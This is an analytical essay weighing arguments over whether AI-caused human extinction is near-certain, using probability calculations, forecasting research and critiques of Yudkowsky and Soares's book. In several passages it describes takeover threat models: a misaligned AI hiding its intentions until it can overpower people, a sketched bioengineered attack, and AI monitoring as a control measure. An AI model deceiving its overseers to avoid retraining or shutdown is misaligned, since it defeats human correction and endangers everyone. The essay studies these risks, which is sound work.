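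Soares argues that doom is disjunctive, meaning that any one of several things is enough to cause it. He says people often think he believes instead in a long chain of events that ends in doom. In his view, survival requires a chain of successes. Researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. The organization that builds the first AGI needs enough of a lead over its competitors to use the solutions, and its managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure. Governments also have to avoid getting in the way.

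MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) applies the same reasoning to an earlier part of the argument, the claim that AI with scientific and engineering ability would quickly outperform humans. Greater speed alone might be enough, as might greater mathematical ability, so a critic who casts doubt on one such advantage still has to deal with the others.

If survival depended on ten independent things, each 80% likely, its chance would be only about 11%. But Soares's requirements aren't independent, because a world that handled one well would probably handle the others well too. Soares accepts this, and says that the length of his list can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. He rates that competence very low, partly because of how the United States government responded to COVID-19. A good deal of his pessimism is therefore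 about institutions and would not follow from the nature of AI alone.

### Carlsmith's calculation

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, listed six conditions that would together lead by 2070 to an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. They concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, and that make plans and understand how gaining power would help them. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each condition, assuming the earlier ones were met.

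| Premise | Credence |
|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways, but still look attractive to use, are much easier to build than safe ones | 40% |
| Some of them do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
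| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The result is the product of the six numbers:

0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. The original estimate had ranged from about 1% to about 40% when Carlsmith tried low and high probabilities for the premises.

Carlsmith made the calculation more than a year before ChatGPT came out, so it is now mostly of historical interest, but it still helps show where the disagreement lies. The near-certain claim is conditional on somebody building superintelligence, so a fair comparison leaves out Carlsmith's first two premises, which are about whether anybody can and will want to build dangerous systems. The probabilities of the other four multiply to about 10%. The comparison is inexact because Carlsmith's systems need not be superintelligent, but the difference to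 explain is roughly the one between 10% and 99%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks calculations like Carlsmith's are misleading. In a 2025 comment under *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate*, he called the 5% a "Multiple Stage Fallacy risk estimate" and complained that it gave only an 80% chance that anyone would even try to build AI agents. Carlsmith's second premise was narrower, concerning strong incentives to build one particular kind of system. Yudkowsky accepted the correction when other commenters pointed this out, but his general objection doesn't depend on that detail.

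Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* discusses a forecast Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, which made Trump's chance of passing all six about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four. On Silver's numbers he had a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

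Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes that people make in such calculations:

- They don't update enough on the earlier stages. A Trump who had already won four times was clearly a stronger candidate than Silver had supposed, and it is hard to take this fully into account before it happens.
- They forget that there may be other routes to the outcome which skip some of the stages.
- They avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, so they can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages.

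The multiplication itself is perfectly valid. For any three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

so any error must be in the numbers that go in or in the choice of stages. Carlsmith had discussed all three problems in the report. The credences were already conditional. Carlsmith acknowledged that catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, and suggested adding a percentage point or two for this. An appendix compressed the argument into three premises, with credences of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again arrived at about 5%. Carlsmith didn't consider this much of a check, having become used to thinking in terms of the original six, but also pointed out that an argument with few premises can hide how much it requires.

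Yudkowsky also called Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy. Kaufman replied below the post that his probabilities were conditional too, and asked to see more examples of how such estimates turn out before anyone calls the method a fallacy. That seems reasonable, because one surprising election doesn't show that multiplied estimates are usually too low.

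The same trick can make doom look likely. Harms imagines someone who divides the next century into years and gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each. Every number sounds optimistic, but together they imply a 63% chance of extinction. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* extends the warning to arguments like Soares's. If five independent routes to disaster each have a 20% chance, disaster is 67% likely, and with ten routes it is 89% likely. Someone who slightly overestimates the probability of every route will therefore end up with a total that is much too high.

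Yudkowsky's objection is a good reason to distrust Carlsmith's 5%, which Carlsmith soon doubled, but it doesn't show how far the number should rise. Suppose timidity led Carlsmith to give two of the last four premises 40% when 70% would have been right, and a third 65% when 80% would have been right. The chance of catastrophe, given the first two premises, would then be about 37%. To reach 95%, the last four probabilities would have to average nearly 99%. Correcting for a habit of choosing middling numbers can't justify probabilities that high without strong evidence about AI itself.

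### A rosy optimist's 2.6%

A more recent calculation comes from a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog and reviewed the book. It lists five things that might save humanity, each assuming that the earlier ones have failed:

- There is a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents.
- There is a 70% chance that ordinary training gives them acceptable goals.
- Failing that, there is a 70% chance that researchers find better methods in time.
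- Failing that, there is a 60% chance that AIs do something frightening enough for people to shut them down.
- Finally, there is a 20% chance that even a superintelligence couldn't kill or disempower everyone.

The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%. The blogger calls this the view of "a rosy optimist" by the standards of people who have studied the subject, but still considers the risk appalling.

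Harms accepts that the blogger tried to use conditional probabilities, but argues that the attempt failed. The third stage assumes that ordinary training hasn't worked, yet some of the blogger's hope at that stage rests on developers doing more of the same training. The first stage includes the possibility of a worldwide ban, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares want, so it hardly counts against them. And for the fourth stage to save anyone, an AI has to be scary, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and keep the technology banned afterwards. If each of these is 80% likely, Harms says, the chance of all five is only one in three. This is also a multiple-stage argument, though Harms is knowingly using the blogger's own arithmetic.

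The first two criticisms are convincing and would raise the estimate considerably, but Harms doesn't claim that they would raise it to 99%. Harms says that a reader without expertise who finishes the book as pessimistic as its authors is probably making an error, since nobody should become extremely confident about a controversial subject from a single book. Harms attributes the authors' own confidence to "many years of throwing huge amounts of effort into looking for solutions" without success. Harms guesses that Yudkowsky is about 99% sure of catastrophe if someone builds a strong superintelligence without any breakthrough in alignment, but adds that Yudkowsky doesn't endorse a specific number.

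If Harms is right, near-certainty is supposed to come from the book's argument combined with experience, some of which is public. For example, Yudkowsky reports in *AGI Ruin* that MIRI tried and failed to find a consistent way to specify an agent that accepts shutdown but doesn't try to bring it about. Such failures are evidence that alignment is hard, but weaker evidence that a much larger field, perhaps with AI's help, will fail too.

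### Would the goals be wrong, and would that kill everyone?

Kraus finds the book's case incomplete because it leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI.

On alignment, Kraus objects that evolution is a poor model for AI development because no engineer was overseeing natural selection who could pause it, run tests and make changes. Bentham's Bulldog also points out that selection was never directed at producing organisms that cared about reproduction as such, whereas developers deliberately train AI to be friendly in many different situations.

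Harms agrees that intelligent designers are an advantage, but doubts that they can foresee enough. Humans evolved before condoms existed, and no AI's training has prepared it for every invention it might face. Harms's example is a digital copy of a human mind that edits itself until all it wants is to work as an accountant. It isn't clear how an AI should treat such a being, and training on polite conversations is unlikely to settle the question. Harms also argues that an AI trained on people's approval will learn their faults, just as one trained by slaveholders would have learned to argue for slavery.

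Clara Collier, who is worried about superintelligence, makes a different objection in *More Was Possible*. She notes that today's most advanced AIs learn from human writing, which is full of human values. When they have acted against people's interests, she says, their motives have been easy to understand. Chatbots flatter their users, for instance, because flattery keeps people talking. Yudkowsky answers in *AGI Ruin* that words record only the surface of human thought, so a system could become very good at producing them while thinking in an utterly alien way.

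Neither side can prove its case, but the disagreement has a limited effect on the final estimate. Much of it falls under Carlsmith's third premise. Raising the probability of that premise from 40% to 95%, with the others unchanged, would increase his overall estimate from 10% to only about 23%.

Even an AI with the wrong goals might leave some people alive. Transformer's *Book Review* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares, who often compare AI's future power over humans with human power over animals, don't convincingly explain why humans keep monkeys around. Their book considers whether an AI might keep humans as workers, trading partners or pets, and rejects each idea. The example of monkeys is not very reassuring, since people have destroyed much of their habitat, and the remaining monkeys survive partly because some humans care about them. But if an AI had a little concern of that kind for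 humans, it might be enough to save some of them.

The word "everyone" in the book's title implies extinction, whereas Carlsmith's catastrophe also includes permanent loss of power, which people could survive. Shlegeris puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at roughly 25%. By that estimate, humanity would have about a 75% chance of avoiding extinction even if a takeover were certain.

### Could an AI physically do it?

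In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky describes how a superintelligence might kill everyone. It emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, and bribes or persuades somebody to mix the proteins in a beaker. The proteins form a tiny factory, which builds self-replicating machines the size of bacteria. The machines spread through the atmosphere, hide in people's blood and kill everyone within the same second. Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound, since a real superintelligence would presumably think of something better.

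Collier doubts that biology is so easy. In a reply to *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a critique of her review of the book, she reports that the biologists she has asked are all extremely skeptical. They think such inventions would need many rounds of real experiments, which take a long time to set up, because the available data and simulations aren't good enough. More generally, she denies that there is a certain level of intelligence at which an AI becomes able to take over the world, because that also depends on what humans and other AIs do to stop it.

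Kraus adds that people could make takeover harder at every obstacle in Sable's story. Laboratories could improve their security, and cheap AI models could watch more powerful ones for signs of malice. By the time a superintelligence exists, there may also be billions of other capable AIs that don't want it to rule the world.

Yudkowsky and Soares have answers to most of this. Kraus reports that they expect a superintelligence to learn far more from existing data than human scientists can, to design its technology with wide margins for error, and to use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. They also think other AIs would be more likely to cooperate with each other than with humans, who wouldn't know how to keep any of them loyal.

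Harms argues that an AI wouldn't need exotic weapons. The European conquest of other continents and the Moon landings required ambition, teamwork, money and labor as well as intelligence, but an ambitious AI could acquire whatever it lacked. It could then take over by using "robots with guns", outcompeting people economically or persuading them to hand over control.

The doubts about biology are reasonable, but they mostly concern how quickly an AI could act. A superintelligence that needed ten years of experiments would be just as deadly as one that needed ten days, unless people used the time to stop it. Even Bentham's Bulldog's optimistic calculation gives only a 20% chance that a superintelligence couldn't defeat humanity, so this doubt reduces the final risk by a fifth.

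### One try or many?

The most important disagreement is over the fourth step. In her review, Collier argues that humanity gets only one chance at alignment if AI leaps from well below human ability to far above it, but that if progress is continuous, researchers can study each generation of AI and use what they learn on the next. She found just two sentences in the book about such a leap, and no defense of the idea. In reply to an earlier version of the review, Yudkowsky said his argument doesn't depend on a leap.

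The critique of Collier's review defends him by pointing out that there must be some first AI capable of taking over the world. If a weaker AI tries and fails, people may learn something useful, but they still won't have experience with an AI that could succeed.

This is true, but almost by definition. It doesn't show how much the first dangerous AI would differ from the one before it, and that difference determines whether old methods would still work. In her reply, Collier admits that her review's language about sudden leaps was too extreme, but she maintains that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on some sharp break between the AIs people have studied and the first dangerous one. She claims only that gradual progress might save humanity, and she thinks the book fails to rule this out.

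Yudkowsky argues that gradual progress wouldn't help enough. Even if an AI's abilities grow smoothly, its opportunity to overpower humans may appear suddenly. Until then, a misaligned AI has good reason to behave well, because humans would otherwise retrain it or switch it off. That reason disappears once it can overpower them. In *AGI Ruin*, he suggests that an AI may only face a real choice about whether to turn on humans when it is already fully dangerous, and that researchers who try to imitate that choice earlier, in a safe setting, would have to predict correctly every problem that will appear later. The book's online supplement compares relying on such tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed tests on Earth.

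This is the strongest part of the claimants' case, and anyone who dismisses the danger has to answer it, but it doesn't establish near-certainty. Spacecraft sometimes work the first time because tests on Earth, though imperfect, are still useful. An AI would also have to hide its intentions at every earlier stage from people looking for them. Harms replies that smarter AIs will be harder to fool with tests, which makes detection less likely but not impossible.

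People might also use AI to solve the problem. Kraus thinks this may be the best reason for optimism, since an AI could be able to help with alignment research before it becomes too dangerous to use. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that an AI clever enough to find the solution would be too clever to trust. In an interview that Harms quotes, Yudkowsky adds that people couldn't reliably check its work. He says that he and Paul Christiano had argued about alignment for ten years, and onlookers still couldn't tell who was right, even though both were honest humans.

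That is a problem for anyone who hopes an AI will produce a complete plan for alignment, but less of one for smaller pieces of research that people can test. The ten-year argument also gives onlookers little reason to be confident that Yudkowsky was the one who was right.

Kraus's third question is about the years before superintelligence. In the book's story, Sable's developers do no real safety testing, and nobody suspects an AI even after Sable starts a plague. Kraus finds this implausible, and expects job losses, scams and perhaps attacks with biological weapons to make governments more careful. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that "humanity isn't great at responding to shocks". They may be right, but such a broad claim about politics would need far more support to justify near-certainty.

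The idea that nothing people learn beforehand will be enough accounts for most of the gap between 10% and 99%. Carlsmith gave low credences to the third, fourth and fifth premises partly because researchers had decades to make progress, testing would reveal many problems, smaller disasters would serve as warnings and the world might finally act after a large one. These are all ways of learning from mistakes, so someone who believes that none of them will work has to raise all three credences. Raising each to 99% would increase the chance of catastrophe from about 10% to about 92%. Most of the remaining 8% would come from Carlsmith's doubt about whether losing power would be a catastrophe.

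The philosopher Will MacAskill objects mainly to this point. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he calls the risk of AI takeover "high, but not extremely high" and gives 1% to 40% as an example. Even so, he expects progress to speed up. His best guess is that once AI can do all AI research, it will make three to five years' worth of progress, at current rates, in a single year, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance of a much larger acceleration.

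MIRI's defenders had told MacAskill that they consider present alignment work insufficient, not irrelevant. He replies that this leaves open how anyone can be so confident that all alignment work will be insufficient. He includes research by advanced AIs, and the extra time that people might gain by controlling misaligned AIs or making deals with them.

Another commenter answers that the question should be why MacAskill is so confident that the work will be *sufficient*. This is a fair argument for caution, because a 10% chance of losing everything is reason enough to want better evidence. But it fails as a defense of 99%, because MacAskill isn't confident that the work will succeed. His range allows up to a 40% chance that it won't be enough.

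## Can near-certainty about an unprecedented event be justified?

Someone can find every step of an argument convincing and still wonder how often convincing arguments turn out to be wrong. This doubt is especially reasonable when the argument is about an unprecedented event, because nobody can check it against past cases. But people are sometimes nearly certain about such events and plainly right, so near-certainty alone doesn't show that someone is prophesying.

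### New events that people can be sure about

A physicist can be far more than 99% sure that a new kind of perpetual motion machine won't work, even if nobody has tested it and the physicist hasn't seen the design. The conservation of energy rules out every such machine, and it has held up in a vast range of experiments that had nothing to do with perpetual motion.

Next week's lottery draw is also a new event, yet its organizers know that any given ticket will almost certainly lose. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), a paper on estimating the risk of global catastrophes, credits Yudkowsky with the observation that people couldn't run lotteries if they couldn't correctly predict probabilities below one in a million.

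In both cases, the new event falls under a rule that people have tested thoroughly on other events. No such rule covers superintelligence, but refusing to estimate the risk isn't a solution either, because doing nothing is still one of the options when a choice is unavoidable. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers warned NASA of a disaster before its fatal launch in 1986. The engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on. People often manage risks with imprecise, disputed probabilities drawn from experts' judgment.

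This is a good reason to have some credence about extinction, but not a very precise one. A person who says 99.5% instead of 95% is claiming to know that the chance of survival is 1 in 200 rather than 1 in 20, and rough judgments can rarely distinguish the two.

### Confidence in the argument itself

Before CERN, the European physics laboratory, switched on the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists tried to reassure them. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one physicist, Michelangelo Mangano, mentioned at a conference probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, which is a decimal point followed by 39 zeros and a one.

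Ord and colleagues argue that nobody should take such a figure at face value. An expert who calculates a risk has worked out how likely the catastrophe is *if the argument behind the calculation is sound*. The overall probability also has to include the possibility that it isn't:

P(catastrophe) = P(sound) × P(catastrophe, given sound) + P(unsound) × P(catastrophe, given unsound)

Suppose an expert calculates a one in a billion risk of catastrophe. There is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the expert's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

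A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is, if anything, too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that biomedical journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers faced the scrutiny that those in leading journals do, and many flawed papers never need retracting. Mistakes can enter through the background theory, the model of a particular case or the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. The designers of a 1954 nuclear test expected at most 8 megatons and got 15 because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

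Flawed arguments can still have true conclusions. An earlier American collider ran for five years based on a safety report that relied partly on the Earth's survival so far. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom then pointed out that this was weaker evidence than it seemed, because people could only observe a planet that had survived. When they corrected the mistake, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

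Ord and colleagues are mainly interested in tiny probabilities, but they note that the same reasoning lowers extremely high ones. Suppose that an argument makes extinction 99% likely, that a reader thinks there is a 90% chance that the argument is sound, and that the reader would put the risk at 20% if it weren't. The reader's overall credence should be:

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.2 ≈ 0.91

This forecast is still grim, but it gives humanity about a 9% chance of survival instead of 1%, so extinction is no longer near-certain. The following table gives the overall risk for other values, again assuming that extinction is 99% likely if the argument is sound.

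| Chance that the argument is sound | Risk if unsound: 20% | Risk if unsound: 50% | Risk if unsound: 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| 95% | 95% | 97% | 98% |
| 90% | 91% | 94% | 97% |
| 70% | 75% | 84% | 93% |
| 60% | 67% | 79% | 91% |

A claimant can therefore stay above 95% without being almost sure of the argument, by believing that superintelligence would probably kill everyone even if this argument failed. This is legitimate, because a flaw in the argument wouldn't prove that superintelligence is safe.

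The best support for near-certainty about an unprecedented event would be a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. CERN's physicists had three arguments that any black holes their collider made would not destroy the Earth. They argued that the black holes would quickly decay, and that any which didn't decay would be unable to shed their electric charge. If black holes did last and lose their charge, those that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see, because cosmic rays would have created them there too. There would be a danger only if all three arguments failed.

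If two independent arguments for doom are each 90% likely to be sound, there is only a 1% chance that both are unsound. If either argument, when sound, made extinction 99% likely, a reader's credence in extinction would rise from 91% with one argument to 98% with both. But the existing arguments are much less independent than that. Most of them assume that a superintelligence would pursue some goal of its own very persistently, so a mistake about that would weaken several of them at once.

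Yudkowsky could also object that any figure he gives already allows for mistakes, and that correcting it would count the same doubt twice. This is fair, but it requires the argument to be even stronger. Suppose that extinction was certain if the argument was sound and 20% likely otherwise. To reach 99% overall, a person would have to be nearly 98.8% sure that the argument was sound, and to reach 99.5%, about 99.4% sure. That is a lot of confidence to place in an argument that covers machine learning, biotechnology and politics, and that well-informed people dispute at almost every step.

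### What a wrong 99% costs

Forecasters use scoring rules to grade predictions once they know the outcome. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. The best possible score is zero, which goes to a forecaster who gave the outcome 100%.

If the true probability of an event is q and a forecaster says p, their expected score is:

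q × ln(p) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)

The expected score is highest when p equals q, so forecasters do best by stating their real credence. Exaggerating lowers the expected score, particularly near the ends of the scale.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −4.61 |

A forecaster who says 99% instead of 70% scores about 0.35 higher if the event happens and about 3.40 lower if it doesn't. Saying 99% therefore gives a higher expected score only if 0.35 × q is greater than 3.40 × (1 − q), so q must be above about 0.91. The reader in the earlier example, with an overall credence of just over 0.91, would expect to score almost as well by saying 70% as by saying 99%, and would do best to say 91%.

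Yampolskiy has given both 99% and 99.99% as his p(doom). Under a logarithmic scoring rule, moving from the first figure to the second raises his score by 0.01 if he is right and lowers it by 4.61 if he is wrong, so the move improves his expected score only if the true probability is above about 99.8%.

These thresholds depend on the scoring rule. The Brier score, another common rule, uses the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Under it, a forecast of 99% has a better expected score than one of 70% whenever the true probability is above 84.5%. The logarithmic rule is harsher because its penalties have no limit, and someone who says 100% and is wrong gets a score of minus infinity.

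People can't use a scoring rule to determine what the evidence supports, and nobody would survive to score a correct prediction of extinction. But 70% and 99% are much further apart than they look. The odds are 7 to 3 and 99 to 1, so moving from 70% to 99% requires evidence that is about 42 times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false.

### How often people are wrong when they are sure

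The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years comparing experts' predictions with what happened. His study covered 82,361 predictions from 284 experts in fields such as politics, economics and journalism, according to a review of his later book *Superforecasting*. David Epstein's *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) reports that 15% of the events these experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of the events they called a sure thing didn't. In Edge's *How to Win at Forecasting*, Tetlock says that analysts who were 80% or 90% confident were often right only 60% or 70% of the time.

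*Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's summary of the book in which Tetlock first reported these results, describes a likely reason. When Tetlock analyzed the experts' predictions, he found that they almost always estimated the odds as if their own view of the world was correct. They rarely considered how likely the event would be if that view was wrong, so they usually left out the second half of Ord and colleagues' formula.

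Thinking about more scenarios didn't help. Tetlock asked some of his experts whether Canada would break up, then asked again with the possibilities divided into detailed stories about elections, referendums and recessions. The probabilities should still have added up to 1, but on average they added up to 1.58. The total reached 2.09 among "foxes", Tetlock's name for experts who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories, although foxes were otherwise the better forecasters. Anyone who estimates the risk from AI by listing ways it could go wrong, or ways it could go right, may make the same mistake.

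People can learn to match their confidence more closely to their accuracy. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, studied 2,860 volunteers who made nearly half a million forecasts for a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence agency. The volunteers got regular feedback on their scores, and their average confidence of 65.4% was close to their actual success rate of 63.3%. An hour of training roughly halved their overconfidence. Even so, forecasts made with complete certainty came true only 84% of the time, and those made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time. Extremely confident forecasts were least reliable when made long before the answer was due.

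These error rates don't apply directly to extinction. The tournament's sponsors avoided questions whose answers they considered more than 90% likely either way, so the volunteers had no easy questions to be certain about. Physicists who reject perpetual motion machines, for example, are not wrong 16% of the time. Collins reports that the economist Bryan Caplan has a similar complaint about Tetlock's original study. Caplan thinks the experts would have looked better if Tetlock had asked some "dumb" questions.

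Yudkowsky and Soares say that extinction is an easy call, but Caplan's easy questions are ones that nearly all informed people would answer the same way. On AI, however, Field contrasts Yampolskiy's 99% with LeCun's belief that the probability is effectively zero. At least one of these experts must be badly overconfident.

Tetlock's work doesn't prove that long-range forecasting is hopeless, though readers often think it does. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) complain that reviewers exaggerated how badly the experts had done. They checked forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead, and found that specialists had beaten generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes. The samples were small, and the researchers had deliberately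 chosen things that have known causes and, unlike AI, change slowly.

### When caution was the mistake

Forecasters who try to avoid overconfidence by expecting the future to be much like the present can also be badly wrong, as the recent history of AI shows. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared various groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been only a little too optimistic.

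Some of the errors were very large. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers were asked when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted such progress. He did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

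Todd had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 7% should happen about one time in fourteen, so one surprise doesn't prove much. But he also set his forecasts far too low on two benchmarks. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but by September it had reached 94%. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he had predicted 23% by the same date, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. He thinks he missed partly because he split the difference between a recent fast trend and an older, slower one. This felt cautious, but the fast trend continued.

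Some forecasters were more accurate. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median forecasts were also close on most other tests, but were 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test.

These results weaken a popular argument against high estimates of doom, that superforecasters are the best judges of the future and are not very worried. Their skill in forecasting politics evidently didn't carry over to AI. Similarly, the pessimists' success in predicting AI's abilities doesn't show that they are right about extinction, because someone could predict every test score and still misjudge the consequences. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now.

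Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, gives examples of AI forecasts that were more accurate about technology than about politics. In 2021 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a detailed description of the next five years. He correctly predicted chatbots, AI agents that write notes to themselves and the approximate size of the largest training runs. But he expected a large surge in AI propaganda and an internet divided into ideological camps, which didn't happen. *AI 2027*, which he later co-wrote, is roughly on track in its technical forecasts but wrongly predicted that China would have centralized its AI laboratories by the middle of 2026. Nardo's explanation is that people could predict AI's abilities by extending lines on graphs, but no such graph exists for how governments will behave.

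Nardo credits the same forecasters with predicting misalignment by conceptual reasoning, which is closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares are doing. But whether misalignment ends in extinction depends partly on politics, which those forecasters have a poor record of predicting.

The near-certain claim is also conditional, which is unusual for a forecasting question. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialized AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but researchers still need to find out how well they handle conditional ones. Consulting a better forecaster, human or machine, therefore wouldn't yet settle whether near-certainty is justified.

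### Is 1% as extreme as 99%?

Defenders of high estimates can reply that the demand for humility applies equally to low ones. Someone with a p(doom) of 1% is 99% sure that the catastrophe won't happen, and needs evidence just as strong as someone who is 99% sure that it will. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the chance of disaster at 5%, and so was 95% confident of avoiding it. That confidence isn't exactly comparable to near-certainty of extinction, because some of it may have come from doubting that anyone would build superintelligence.

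The soundness formula also applies to optimistic arguments. Suppose an argument for safety puts the risk at 0.1%, and a reader thinks the argument has a 90% chance of being sound and would put the risk at 20% if it is not. The reader's overall estimate of the risk is then 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 2.1%, more than twenty times the original figure.

Most people feel that dismissing a prediction of doom takes less argument than making one, and for most such predictions they are right. Nobody needs an elaborate argument to think it very unlikely that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues explain that, because there is no plausible way for this to happen, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause the disaster. Superintelligence is different because people have described ways it could kill everyone, and critics have to say why these are unlikely.

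Each side also tends to treat its own prediction as the default. Optimists see extinction as one specific disaster among many possible futures, while Yudkowsky and Soares see survival as the unusual outcome, because only a small fraction of the goals a superintelligence might have would leave room for humans. Counting possibilities can't settle the disagreement, since the count depends on how a person divides them up. Both sides need evidence about what AI developers will produce.

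A person with no strong evidence either way should put the probability of human extinction from AI somewhere in the middle, which is already alarming. A low estimate therefore isn't automatically the modest one.

A high estimate is not automatically the responsible one. Collins reports that some of Tetlock's experts excused their false alarms as "the right mistake", since it is better to be safe than sorry. Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for this, and these experts still did worse than the others. If a possible disaster is bad enough, a 10% chance can justify precautions, so people don't need to raise their estimate to 99% to be safe.

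### An overconfident forecaster or a prophet?

Yudkowsky has himself written against excessive certainty. In his 2008 essay *Infinite Certainty*, he argued that someone who is 99.99% confident of a statement is claiming they could make ten thousand equally confident statements and be wrong about once. In *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, also from 2008, he argued that no evidence could justify complete certainty.

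By the first essay's standard, the 99.5% Yudkowsky once gave a reporter is a claim that he could make 200 predictions of this kind and get only one wrong. The volunteers in Moore and colleagues' tournament got about 32 out of every 200 wrong when they were completely certain. Their questions were different from his, but Yudkowsky would need a good reason to expect to be wrong only a thirtieth as often, and he doesn't give one in his published argument.

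That is a reason to call him overconfident, but overconfidence is common among forecasters and doesn't make them prophets. How the speaker treats the possibility that the argument is unsound matters more. An overconfident forecaster has underestimated that possibility, but should become less sure if somebody finds a flaw in one of the steps, and can say roughly by how much. Someone who predicts the future from a revelation may admit to having misread it, but doesn't think the revelation itself could be mistaken.

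People can also drift from one attitude to the other. Tetlock contrasted his foxes with "hedgehogs", experts who apply one big idea to everything. When events surprised them, foxes changed their minds by about 59% of the amount probability theory required, and hedgehogs by only 19%. In some exercises the hedgehogs became more confident of the view that had just failed. They had started with theories and evidence, but came to treat the theory much as a believer treats scripture.

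Yudkowsky has set out his argument in steps that anyone can criticize, and many people have. In that respect he is a forecaster. His followers are harder to classify if they adopt his level of confidence as well as his argument. Harms traces that confidence to years of looking for solutions and not finding them, an experience most readers can't share or fully check. A reader who says 99% because Yudkowsky does is trusting his authority much as patients trust a doctor's, although Yudkowsky, unlike a doctor, has no earlier cases to learn from because nobody has yet seen a superintelligence.

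## Is the predicted extinction fated or avoidable?

AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) points out that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately put an "if" in their book's title. Soares cites this word when people ask him about hope. In Raskin's *Interview with Nate Soares*, he says that the title isn't *We All Die* and that there is "plenty of hope that we live". He says world leaders could decide they don't want to die and stop the work.

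The overall forecast of extinction therefore depends on politics as well as on the book's thesis. If a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that somebody builds superintelligence with methods like today's, and a 95% chance that it would then kill everyone, the reader should put extinction by this route at 0.6 × 0.95, or 57%. If governments then signed a strong treaty and the reader cut the first figure to 10%, the forecast would fall to 9.5%, even though the reader still thought superintelligence would be 95% likely to kill everyone if built.

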